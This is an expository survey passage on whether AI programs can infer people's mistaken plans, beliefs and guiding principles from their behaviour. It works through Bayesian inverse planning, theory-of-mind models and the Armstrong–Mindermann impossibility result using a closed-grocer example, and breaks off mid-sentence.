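# Whether machines can infer that people hold mistaken beliefs or principles

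## From mistaken plans to mistaken beliefs and principles

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. People do it routinely, and researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence have written programs that do it too. Their usual method is inverse planning, in which the researcher writes a model of how goals and beliefs produce actions, and the program uses it to infer the goals from the actions. Early programs assumed that people act close to optimally, but later ones allow for failure. A program might learn from a failure that the person planned badly. It is harder to say whether it could also learn that the person believes something false or lives by a rule that has stopped making sense, and researchers disagree about this.

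Children as young as 18 months can infer a person's goal from a failed attempt. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) gave 24 infants of that age ten chances to help a man who was having trouble with a task. In one task, he tried to put magazines into a cabinet but bumped into its closed doors, and infants opened the doors for him. In the control version, he bumped into the closed doors while trying to lift the magazines onto the top of the cabinet, and infants opened them significantly less often. The bump and the closed doors were the same in both versions, so the infants must have been responding to what he was trying to do. They helped reliably in six of the ten tasks, and most of the help came within ten seconds, before the man had looked at the child or spoken.

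*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that infers a person's goal even when the person thinks only a few steps ahead and the plan fails. In MIT's announcement of the work, *Building machines that better understand human goals* (Gordon, 2020), Tan Zhi-Xuan hoped that the approach, which could already tell when plans are mistaken, might eventually do the same for "mistaken beliefs, assumptions, and guiding principles".

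A machine that treats every failure as a choice will conclude that people did not want what they failed to get. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A program could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values. Zhi-Xuan had social media in mind, where algorithms rely on unplanned use. A machine that is too ready to find mistakes also does harm, because it will "correct" people who knew what they were doing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that well-meant assistance can reduce human autonomy.

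### A closed shop and four ways to end up there

A woman walks to the family grocer's near her home and finds it closed, while a supermarket in the next street is open. If she wanted groceries, something has gone wrong, and there are at least four possible explanations.

She may have slipped, which would make this a mistaken action. She set out for the supermarket with her mind on something else and, out of habit, took the turning she takes most days. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason calls this a strong habit intrusion and estimates that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are of this kind.

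She may have failed to think ahead. She knows that the shop shuts early on Wednesdays and that it is Wednesday, but she left the house without putting the two together. Her plan is mistaken, though the beliefs behind it are true. The standard example in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) is locking oneself out of the house after forgetting the keys.

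She may think the shop is open, perhaps because she hasn't heard that it changed its hours last week. Walking there was sensible given what she believes, so the mistake is in her belief.

Or she may be following a rule, "always buy from the family shop", which she adopted years ago to keep a struggling owner in business. The owner has since grown rich and opens when he feels like it. She knows this, and knows the shop may well be closed, but her rule tells her to go, so she goes. Her beliefs are true and her plan follows from her rule. If there is a mistake, it is in the rule, which no longer serves its purpose.

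Reason sorts errors by asking whether the person intended to act, whether the actions went as planned, and whether the plan achieved its end. In his medical examples, one physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, which is a slip. Another uses the wrong formula when adjusting an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease, and a junior doctor makes no adjustment because he or she does not know that kidney disease requires one. These errors differ, but each patient may get too much of a drug. Reason's questions separate the cases, but they start from what the person intended, which an observer who sees only the behaviour does not know.

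To identify a slip, the observer would need to know where the woman meant to go, and the length of her detour helps somewhat. Alanqary and colleagues point out that someone who takes one step out of the door and turns back for their keys seems to have made a mistaken action, while someone who gets as far as the bus stop more likely made a mistaken plan. If the woman goes all the way to the grocer's and tries the handle, a momentary slip becomes less likely, and the observer now needs to know what she had seen and heard about the opening hours. A notice she read yesterday would point to poor planning, whereas a change of hours she had no way of learning about would point to a false belief.

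Judging the rule requires a different kind of knowledge, namely what the rule was for and whether she would still endorse it if she thought about it. In a comparison by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, as described in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shopper carries a list, and a detective who follows the shopper writes down whatever goes into the basket. If the list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper corrects the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they are supposed to match the facts. A rule such as "always buy from the family shop" is more like the shopper's list, and no fact about the street can make it false in the way that a fact can make her belief about the opening hours false.

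All this assumes that she made a mistake at all. She may have wanted the walk.

### Rewards, policies and beliefs

Researchers describe the problem using a few terms. A *state* is one complete way things could be, which here means where the woman is and whether the shop is open. An *action* is something she can do in a state, such as walking to the grocer's. A *reward function* represents her preferences by giving each outcome a number for how much she values it. Suppose it gives 10 to groceries from the family shop, 6 to groceries from the supermarket and 0 to a locked door. A *policy* specifies what she does, or how likely she is to take each action, in every state.

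She does not know which state she is in, so her policy has to choose actions based on her beliefs. In this literature, a *belief* is a set of probabilities, one for each possible state. If she gives "open" a probability of 90 per cent, walking to the grocer's is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her on average, which is more than the supermarket's 6. Below 60 per cent, the supermarket is the better choice. A belief is false when it gives a high probability to a state that is not the actual one, even if the belief is reasonable.

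*Bayes' rule* is the recipe for changing such probabilities when evidence comes in. Take each hypothesis H, multiply its probability by how likely it made the evidence E, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100 per cent:

P(H | E) ∝ P(H) × P(E | H)

The woman can use the rule on the way. Suppose that from the corner she sees dark windows, which have a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the shop is closed and a 10 per cent chance if it is open. Multiplying her prior belief in each possibility by the chance of dark windows gives 0.9 × 0.1 for "open" and 0.1 × 0.9 for "closed". These are equal, so her belief in "open" drops from 90 per cent to 50. The grocer's is now worth 5 to her, and she turns towards the supermarket even though her reward function has not changed.

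An observer who knows that the shop is closed and sees her walk there can apply the same rule to weigh three explanations for her walk. The figures in the first two columns are invented, and the rest are calculated from them using Bayes' rule.

| Explanation | Probability before the walk | Chance that she walks there | Probability after the walk | The same, if the observer rules out false beliefs |
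|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants groceries, believes the shop is open | 20% | 90% | 68% | 0% |
| Wants groceries, knows the shop is closed, slips | 70% | 5% | 13% | 41% |
| Knows the shop is closed, wants the walk | 10% | 50% | 19% | 59% |

The 70 per cent in the middle row covers everyone who wants groceries and knows that the shop is closed, and the 5 per cent is the chance that such a person slips. The last column illustrates the worry about failure and choice in numbers. An observer who assumes that she knows what the observer knows concludes that she probably did not want groceries. The arithmetic is correct, but the observer never considered that she might not know the shop is closed.

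The same is true of published models. Evans and colleagues consider a person whose route would make sense as a walk to a noodle shop, which is closed. If the person was confident that it was open, the route fits best with a strong liking for noodles, but if they did not believe it was open, the route is not evidence about whether they like noodles. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), someone walks through three rooms, with a Japanese restaurant coming into view only in the third, then turns back and ends up at a Chinese restaurant. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the walk suggests that the person wanted Japanese food most and settled for Chinese. If it is open, the same walk does not fit any strong preference. The observer therefore needs to know both the state of the world and how much of it the walker could see.

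### Why beliefs are harder than plans

An observer can catch a mistaken plan using a single model of the world. Alanqary and colleagues explicitly assume that the person and the observer share a model of the environment, so they agree about where the doors and keys are and what each action does. The observer can then simulate the person's plan in this model, see that it ends at a locked door, and ask how short-sighted a planner would have to be to choose it.

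That procedure fails for false beliefs. An observer who shares the woman's belief that the shop is open sees her errand as sensible. An observer who knows the shop is closed but assumes that she knows it too gets the result in the last column of the table. To find the mistake, the observer has to distinguish what she believes from what is true, and infer her beliefs from evidence.

People's beliefs can also vary in many more ways than their short-sightedness in planning. In the 2020 program, a person's planning errors depend mainly on one quantity, the number of states the person examines before acting. But ten yes-or-no facts about a neighbourhood make 1,024 possible states, and a belief assigns a probability to each. Most of these possible beliefs are far-fetched, since people get their beliefs from what they see and hear, but an observer has to know what the person saw and heard to use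 that fact.

Children also seem to find mistaken beliefs harder to infer than mistaken plans. In the usual test, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in one cupboard, his mother moves it while he is out, and the child has to say where Maxi will look. Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Actions do not speak louder than words*, report that children typically pass from about the age of four, more than two years after infants open cabinets for strangers. According to *Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words*, a child who ignores the other person's belief predicts what that person will do from the person's desire and the child's own knowledge of where things are.

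Some psychologists think that infants can do better. In one experiment, 18-month-olds saw a toy moved from one box to another while an adult wasn't watching. When the adult then struggled to open the empty box, the infants tended to open the one with the toy, which looks like an understanding of false belief. But as Wenzel and colleagues recount, other researchers later had the adult struggle with a third box that had always been empty, so that the false belief could not explain the struggle. Infants still went to the toy, so knowing what the adult wanted was enough. Wenzel and colleagues also tried to repeat a related experiment, with 48 infants, and failed. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), a collaboration of many laboratories, tested something simpler, whether people's eye movements distinguish someone who knows a fact from someone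 who does not. The eye movements of 703 adults did, but those of 521 toddlers did not in the way the researchers had predicted. Toddlers in pilot studies had, however, looked ahead to where a goal would lead. In favor of infant understanding, *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points* reports that 18-month-olds pointed more often for a partner with wrong information than for one with none. Whether infants understand false beliefs is still an open question. Even older children's failures may be partly due to the language or self-control that the tests demand, so they are only suggestive evidence of how hard the inference itself is.

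The dispute about machines is whether they can infer what a person believes about the world, and from what evidence. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) represents the view that an observer can infer beliefs and desires together by modelling how they jointly produce actions. An impossibility theorem supports the opposing view that behaviour can never reveal what someone believes, because too many combinations of desires and errors produce the same actions. A middle view is that modest assumptions about what people want, or about when they reason well, resolve much of this ambiguity. A philosophical argument about interpretation adds that nobody can attribute an error to the woman without first agreeing with her about nearly everything else, including what a shop is. The last view is that her rule raises a separate question, because an observer who knew everything she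 believes would still have to say what makes a principle mistaken.

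## Inferring beliefs and goals together from a model of how people err

The optimistic view relies on the fact that people's mistakes follow patterns. Someone who rarely thinks ahead gets locked out in predictable ways, and someone who hasn't heard about new opening hours turns up at the old ones. If a researcher can write a program that makes the same mistakes when given a goal and some beliefs, they can also use it to infer goals and beliefs from behaviour. The program tries many combinations of goal, belief and weakness, calculates how likely each was to produce the observed behaviour, and keeps those that score highest.

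The usual alternative is to treat mistakes as random noise on top of good choices. Evans and colleagues object that real mistakes are systematic. One of their examples is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses most of its appeal over the first few days of delay and little after that. Under the simplest formula, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its face value. A person who discounts this way prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them. If both rewards are delayed by another 30 days, the person prefers the $110, because it is worth $3.44 to them and the $100 is worth $3.23. Random noise would make a person choose the smaller sum occasionally at any delay, but a hyperbolic discounter chooses it mostly when it is available immediately, and an observer can look for that difference.

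Mistakes can even help an observer infer what someone values. If a shopper always goes to the shop she values more, her choices show which shop she prefers but not by how much, however long the observer watches. Now suppose she errs more often when the shops are close in value, so that she picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/2)), where x is the gap in value. She gets it right 88 per cent of the time when the gap is 4 but only 62 per cent when it is 1, so the observer can work out the gap from her rate of error. *Human irrationality* (2021) proves more generally that in some cases rational behaviour carries no information about a person's rewards, while certain irrational behaviour carries as much as any behaviour could. However, the observer needs the right model of the irrationality, which is hard to get according to the paper, and the result is about inferring what people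 value, not what they believe.

### Working backwards from a failed plan

The 2020 program by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues uses an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. One of its test domains is a maze game in which a player tries to reach one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once.

The program contains a model of a player who thinks only so far ahead. Whenever this player needs a plan, it draws a search budget, which is the number of states it will examine before it acts. Medium budgets are common, and very long ones are rare. At the main experiments' settings the average works out at 38 states. The player tends to examine promising states first, but not reliably:

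P(examine s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g)/γ)

Here f(s, g) is the cost of getting to state s plus a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal g, and γ sets how erratic the search is. When the budget runs out, the player has a partial plan leading to the last state it picked. It carries out that plan, then makes another from where it ends up. It also replans if it lands in a state that is not in the plan.

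A player like this can make its own goal unreachable. In one maze, it wants the blue gem and should collect two more keys before opening anything. Instead, it uses up its first key on the nearest door because that brings it closer to the gem, and then it can never reach the gem.

The observing part of the program starts with a batch of guesses, ten for each possible goal in the reported experiments. Each guess consists of a goal and a plan, which is empty at first. When the player moves, the program extends any plan that does not yet reach that far by running the short-sighted planner again. It then multiplies the weight of each guess by the probability of what it has just observed, if that guess were right:

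w ← w × P(o | s)

The program lowers the weight of guesses whose plans don't match what the person does. When a few guesses have most of the weight, it can drop the guesses with little weight and copy those with a lot. It can also bring back a goal that it dropped too early, though the main experiments didn't use this step. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight that belongs to guesses with that goal.

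In the blue-gem maze, the program is undecided among the three gems when the player picks up the first key. It rules out the red gem when the player walks past that gem's door, and it settles on blue when the player unlocks the first door on the way to the blue gem. By then the blue gem is out of reach, so a program that assumes people pursue only what they can still get would have to rule it out. The program in the maze example still chooses blue because a short-sighted player who wanted the blue gem would probably have unlocked that door, while one who wanted another gem would have had little reason to.

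The method is fast because, for each guess, it plans only as far ahead as the player has moved. The method it was tested against, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, calculates how good every action is in every state, for every possible goal, before it processes any of the player's moves. The table compares the two methods after the player has completed three quarters of each path.

| Domain | Possible goals | True goal ranked first: plan search | True goal ranked first: rival | Seconds per step: plan search | Seconds per step: rival |
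|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Block Words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

The rival method does no better than chance in the maze and in Intrusion Detection, largely because its advance computation did not converge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a version that was given all the paths beforehand. That version is impractical, but at the three-quarter mark it ranked the true goal first more often than plan search did in all four domains. Plan search's advantage in the table is therefore largely computational. Its model of short-sightedness helps earlier on. After a quarter of each path in the maze, plan search had the right goal 74 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for the rival that was given the paths.

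The program also needs roughly the right model of error. In Block Words, where players stack lettered blocks to spell a word, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent when players used a cruder rule of thumb than the one in the program's model. However, such players also behave more randomly, and their goals are harder for anyone to infer. With five human players, the program correctly inferred the goal 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in Block Words, which is good for a model that nobody had fitted to them.

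### One picture of the world for two people

Alanqary and colleagues added two more kinds of mistake to this program. At each step the player may confuse the goal with a similar one, for example by stacking "paer" when the word is "pear", and may later correct the mistake. The player may also take a random action instead of the planned one. The program can then compare a confused goal, a short-sighted plan and a random action as possible explanations for the player's behavior.

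The candidate explanations do not include false beliefs, because the program treats its own model of the environment as the person's too. If the woman walks to the closed grocer's because she thinks it is open, the program can only attribute her walk to one of the three kinds of mistake it models or to some other goal. The 2020 version lets a player make a new plan after a surprise, so it can handle people who are wrong about the world. But its guesses do not include what the player believed, so it cannot report a false belief.

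Researchers on question-answering systems had met the same difficulty much earlier. Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference* (1986) criticised systems that inferred a user's plan by assuming that user and system held the same beliefs about what actions do. In Pollack's analysis, having a plan means intending certain actions and believing, rightly or wrongly, that they are possible and will achieve the goal. If someone intends to ring the hospital to find out how Kathy is, they have a plan even if Kathy went home yesterday.

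One of Pollack's examples is a user of a computer mail system who wants to stop Tom from reading a file and asks how to make it readable only by faculty members. Tom is the system manager, so file permissions do not apply to him. If the user does not know Tom's job, the useful reply is "he's the system manager". If the user knows Tom's job but not that system managers can read every file, the reply has to explain that they can. A system that keeps one set of beliefs about commands for both parties cannot represent the second mistake. Pollack's own system, SPIRIT, kept a separate set for each party and compared them. It was a small demonstration that handled a few key examples, and its users made the task easier by saying what they wanted, whereas an observer who watches the woman walk down the street has to work out her goal as well as her belief.

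### Making belief an unknown

Evans and colleagues do this by describing a person with five quantities:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

The term p(s) is the belief the person starts with. U is the person's utilities, which serve as the reward function. Y is the person's type. One type does not discount the future, a "naive" one discounts hyperbolically without expecting to, and a "sophisticated" one discounts the same way but plans around it. The discount rate is k, and α sets how noisy the person's choices are.

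Given these five quantities, the model says how likely each action is. It takes the average utility the person expects from an action, written EU(a), over all the states the person thinks possible, with later rewards discounted. The person then chooses by a rule known as softmax:

P(a) ∝ e^(α × EU(a))

If α is zero, every action is equally likely, and as α grows the person chooses the best-looking action more and more reliably. "Best-looking" depends on p(s), so a person with a false belief will reliably do the wrong thing. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to whole persons:

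P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

The result is a joint posterior, which assigns a probability to every combination of belief, utilities, type, discount rate and noise. Evans and colleagues compute it by evaluating every point on a grid of possible values.

In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop on two days out of three and at a vegetarian café on the third. A model without discounting infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The full model assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café but giving in when a doughnut is close at hand. The walk might have been a trip to the noodle shop by someone who didn't know it was closed, or a detour to avoid passing the doughnut shop. The joint posterior assigns a probability to each explanation.

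Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, pay more attention to where beliefs come from. Their example is a student looking for lunch on a campus that has three food trucks but only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck from the office door, but walks past it and round a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the other spot, and goes back to the Korean one.

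A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese best would have stopped at the second. That leaves the Mexican truck, which was not on campus that day. Each step takes a little effort, so the walk only made sense if the student thought there was a fair chance of finding that truck. The model therefore infers both a preference and a false belief from one path, as did most people who watched it.

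For a single action, the calculation is:

P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, P (inside the brackets) is what the student perceives, B₀ and B₁ are the student's beliefs before and after perceiving it, D is the student's desires and A is the action. From right to left, the terms represent how plausible the initial beliefs and desires were, what the student would see in that situation, what they would believe after seeing it, and what they would do given that belief and those desires. So the observer has evidence about a belief from both what the student could see and what the student did next.

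Baker and colleagues also built a simpler version of the model, called TrueBelief, in which the student always knows where the trucks are. This version can only treat the walk as noise, because a student who knew that the Mexican truck was missing would have had no reason to go round the building.

In the full model, though, the student plans almost perfectly apart from random lapses. Zhi-Xuan's program models poor planners with true beliefs, while Baker's models good planners with false ones. The observer of the closed shop has to allow for both poor planning and false beliefs to tell whether a woman forgot that it was Wednesday or never heard about the new hours. Evans's model partly does this, because its naive type plans badly in one particular respect.

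*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor to the 2020 program. It uses the same maze game but hides the keys in boxes, so the program must also infer where the player believes they are. If the player opens box 2, finds it empty and then goes to box 3 without trying box 1, the program infers that the player thought the key more likely to be in box 3 than in box 1. The new program drops the 2020 program's limit on the player's search budget. It assumes that the player knows the shortest route in every state the player thinks possible, and errs only because of its beliefs and noise. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses nearly the same equations.

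### The closed shop in numbers

The woman's errand can be worked through by hand with invented figures. Suppose the observer knows that the grocer's is closed, but not which shop she prefers or whether she believes the grocer's is open. The observer gives even odds on her preference and a probability of 0.2 that she believes it is open, and treats the two as independent. She walks to the grocer's with probability 0.9 if she prefers it and believes it is open, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

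| She prefers | She believes the grocer's is | Probability before the walk | Chance that she walks there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grocer's | open | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| The grocer's | closed | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| The supermarket | open | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The supermarket | closed | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.18. The two rows in which she believes the grocer's is open contribute 0.10, so the probability that she holds the false belief is now 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. The rows in which she prefers the grocer's contribute 0.13, so the probability that she prefers it is now 0.13/0.18, or about 0.72. The two conclusions depend on each other, because if she thinks the shop is open, she almost certainly prefers it, but if she knows it is closed, there is still an even chance that she prefers it.

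Now suppose she walked past a notice about the new hours yesterday, and the observer starts with a probability of 0.02 that she believes the shop is open. The same walk then raises that probability to 0.010/0.108, or about 0.09. In both cases the walk multiplies the odds of a false belief by five. To judge whether she is mistaken, the observer also needs the prior odds, which have to come from what she could have seen and heard.

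An observer who assumes that she knows the facts is left with only the two "closed" rows. The walk is equally likely in both, so the observer's probability that she likes the family shop stays at 50 per cent, even though her walk was quite good evidence that she does.

### A guiding principle as one more unknown

None of these models includes a rule such as "always buy from the family shop", but the mathematics has room for one. Evans's type Y is already a label that says what kind of chooser a person is, and a principle could be another such label. It might add a bonus to some actions or rule others out. It might also affect which goals a person takes up in the first place. If n stands for the principle, g for the goal, b for the belief and a for the actions, the calculation becomes:

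P(n, g, b | a) ∝ P(n) × P(g | n) × P(b) × P(a | b, g, n)

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) similarly adds the relationship between two people to an inverse planning model, so the model can infer that relationship from their actions.

In the first version of the shop example, the false belief had a prior probability of 0.2. Suppose the observer also gives a probability of 0.1 that the woman follows the rule, and that anyone who follows it walks to the grocer's with probability 0.9, whatever they believe or prefer. After her walk, the probability that she follows the rule rises from 10 to 36 per cent. The probability of a false belief is now 43 per cent instead of 56, because following the rule would also explain the walk.

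An observer can tell a rule from a false belief by watching what the person does after learning the facts. In this case, she has tried the locked door, so she now knows about the hours. If she sets out for the grocer's at the same time the next week, a false belief can no longer explain it. The probability that she follows the rule rises to 83 per cent, and the probability that she was misinformed the first time falls to 26 per cent. This depends on the 0.9 and the 0.1 being about right, and on the observer having thought of the rule. The second trip also shows only that she has the rule, which could be a good one.

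### What the extra unknowns cost

Each new unknown multiplies the number of combinations to check. Adding the rule turned four rows into eight. Ying and colleagues checked every combination of goal, state and belief in their mazes, which meant between 120 and 5,940 of them, and this took between 0.1 and 20 seconds for each action they observed. To keep the list of beliefs finite, they allowed only those that one can make by sharing out three equal portions of probability among the possible states. With n states there are

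n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6

such beliefs. Three states give 10, and the 1,024 states that come from ten yes-or-no facts give about 179 million. The program has to combine each belief with every state and every goal, which for four goals, as in the mazes, makes more than 700 billion combinations. If the time grew in step with that number, the program would need decades for each action, and with ten candidate principles it would need centuries. Ying and colleagues say themselves that their method does not scale readily to large belief spaces.

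Baker and colleagues suggest that an observer could reduce the computation by alternating between guessing the desires with the beliefs held fixed and guessing the beliefs with the desires held fixed. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) reduces it by keeping a separate probability for each object's location. Ten yes-or-no facts then need only ten numbers, but a belief represented this way cannot include that if the grocer's is shut, the baker's probably is too.

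Another option is to train a neural network to make the inference directly. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, did this with simulated walkers who moved among 24 places. All the places were open, but many of the walkers believed that three to five were closed. The network's main clue is that a walker has stopped going to a place it used to visit. It scored 33 per cent on a measure that combines the share of false beliefs it found with the share of its findings that were right. An observer who always answers "open" would score zero, so the network had learned a little.

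Doering and colleagues also trained a version with no belief component, and it predicted where walkers were going about as well as the full one. Training a program only to predict where people go therefore does little to make it infer their beliefs correctly. Doering and colleagues had to supply the walkers' actual beliefs during training, which they could do only because they had written the simulation. They had also fixed each walker's preferences, whereas a real person who stops visiting a café may no longer like it. They do not claim that behaviour alone would have been enough to teach the program to infer beliefs.

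Faster computation does not help with choosing the hypotheses. Doering's network can find only one kind of false belief, that an open place is closed. If a person's real mistake is not among the hypotheses, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among them, and a wrong one can come out as highly probable.

Pollack's system builds the list by taking one of its own beliefs, such as "these permissions keep out anyone who is not on the faculty and is not the system manager", and deleting one of the conditions. The result is a false belief that a sensible user might well hold. If no small change like this explains the question, the system does not attribute a false belief to the user. Pollack's example is that "Huh?" is a reasonable answer to a user who asks how to stand on his head because he wants to talk to Kathy.

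The same method might find mistaken principles. The woman's rule looks like the sensible rule "buy from the family shop while the owner is struggling" with its condition missing. To find the mistake this way, the observer would already need to have the sensible version and be right about it. Pollack's system treats its own beliefs as complete and correct. Pollack concedes in a footnote that a more general system would have to drop this assumption and sometimes correct itself instead of the user.

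## Why behaviour alone fits too many minds

The programs described so far all start with a model of how people turn goals and beliefs into actions, which a researcher has to write. On the pessimistic view, no amount of watching people could show whether that model is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a version of this. Suppose an observer knew what the woman at the closed shop would do in every possible situation. The observer could still attribute any goal to her and explain any action that didn't serve it as a mistake.

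### Any wish fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, where the planner is whatever turns the reward function into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner contains the person's planning skill, biases, memory lapses and false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among the failures they have in mind. Whether the woman goes to the grocer's or the supermarket depends on whether she thinks the grocer's is open. Her tastes are the same either way, so the difference lies in her planner. An observer who cannot work out her planner therefore cannot work out her beliefs.

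To make the task as easy as possible, the paper assumes that the observer has perfect knowledge of the person's policy π and the environment. The observer can already predict everything the person will do, so further watching would add nothing, and the only task left is to split π into a planner p and a reward function R. Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

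To prove this, let p be the planner that produces the policy π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so the policy doesn't rule out any reward function.

This works because a planner determines how a person would act under every reward function they might have had, and the observer sees how they act under only one. Nobody has seen what the woman would do if she had different tastes.

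Three pairs of planner and reward function fit any policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | Her walk to the closed shop |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, and walks there anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π prescribes, 0 for any other | She wants to take exactly the steps she takes |
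| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π prescribes, 0 for any other | She hates every step, and always does what she hates most |

With the second reward function, a perfectly rational planner that looked far ahead would take the same steps as a greedy one, because no other course could earn more than 1 per step. This holds whatever the planner believes about the end of the street. The observer can therefore treat the woman as perfectly rational and attribute to her any belief about the shop, true or false.

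The third pair is made by taking the planner and reward function that describe the woman correctly and reversing both. All the rewards are reversed, and the planner aims for the opposite of what it aimed for before. The two reversals cancel out, so the new pair predicts the same behaviour. Any pair can be reversed this way. A helper who accepted the reversed pair would try to give her what she likes least.

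Different combinations of wishes and beliefs can also explain the same behaviour in less contrived cases. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged from the odds that Bob's hand is weaker. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that his hand is stronger. The call is rational under either explanation, but if Bob's hand is in fact weaker, her belief is true in the first and false in the second.

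### What ignorance could cost

Not knowing which pair is right matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose a helper can order groceries from the family shop, order them from the supermarket, or do nothing. One reward function gives 1 for the family shop, −1 for the supermarket and 0 for nothing. Another swaps the first two values. A helper who picks the wrong shop gets 2 less than the best possible reward, and this shortfall is called *regret*. If the helper does nothing, the regret is 1 whichever reward function is right, and no choice guarantees a smaller regret.

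The same holds in general. Let M and m be the highest and lowest possible totals under R, and let V be the helper's total. If R is the true reward function, the helper's regret is M − V. If the true reward function is −R, the best possible total is −m and the helper gets −V, so the regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains this proof for machines whose reward signal may be wrong in unknown ways, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people. They describe the potential regret as near-maximal in their introduction, but the theorem guarantees only half the maximum. This is also a worst case, so it matters little if the helper has good reason to think that the woman likes groceries.

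### Why simple explanations do not win

Many theories fit any set of facts, so scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of something.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the shortest program for the woman's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits gives the policy, and that instruction might take 100 bits. So no pair that fits can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because the pair and the instruction together would then be a shorter program for the policy. Turning the policy into a degenerate pair also takes only a short instruction. If that is another 100 bits, the degenerate pairs are at most 1,000,100 bits long, within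 200 bits of the simplest possible explanation.

A sensible pair, one that people would accept as a fair account of her wishes and mistakes, is probably longer. It has to specify how far each of her actions falls short of what she wants. The paper's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in this person. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both between and within cultures, and the same person may change their mind. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that a sensible pair contains a lot of information that is not in the policy.

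Favouring simplicity doesn't rule out reversed pairs either, because a planner that picks the lowest number takes about as long to write down as one that picks the highest. Penalising slow programs doesn't help, since the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would rule out all three pairs in the table, but an observer could meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner for half of all situations and the greedy one for the rest.

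### Nineteen unknowns and three numbers

Economists ran into a similar problem when modelling people who make no planning errors. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that treat people as rational planners whose choices look partly random to an observer. The observer wants to know a person's rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and their discount factor, which determines how much less a reward is worth if it comes one step later.

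Take a tiny world with three states, in which the woman is at home, at the corner or at the crossroads. In each she can turn towards the grocer's or towards the supermarket. Her policy is the probability that she turns towards the grocer's in each state, which makes three numbers. The unknowns are:

- 6 rewards, one for each action in each state;
- 12 beliefs, because each of those six actions could lead to any of three states, and two probabilities fix the third;
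- 1 discount factor.

That makes 19 unknowns. Years of watching would make the three numbers more precise but would never produce a fourth. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |S|²|A| + 1 unknowns and |S|(|A| − 1) numbers to find them with, so ten states and four actions give 401 unknowns and 30 numbers. (Rawat and Rust print a formula that gives 22 unknowns for the small world. It includes only three of the rewards, but all 18 transition probabilities, six of which follow from the others.)

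Even if the observer somehow knew her beliefs and her discount factor, there would be six rewards to find from three numbers. The freedom that remains is called *reward shaping*. Pick any number h(s) for each state, and change the rewards to

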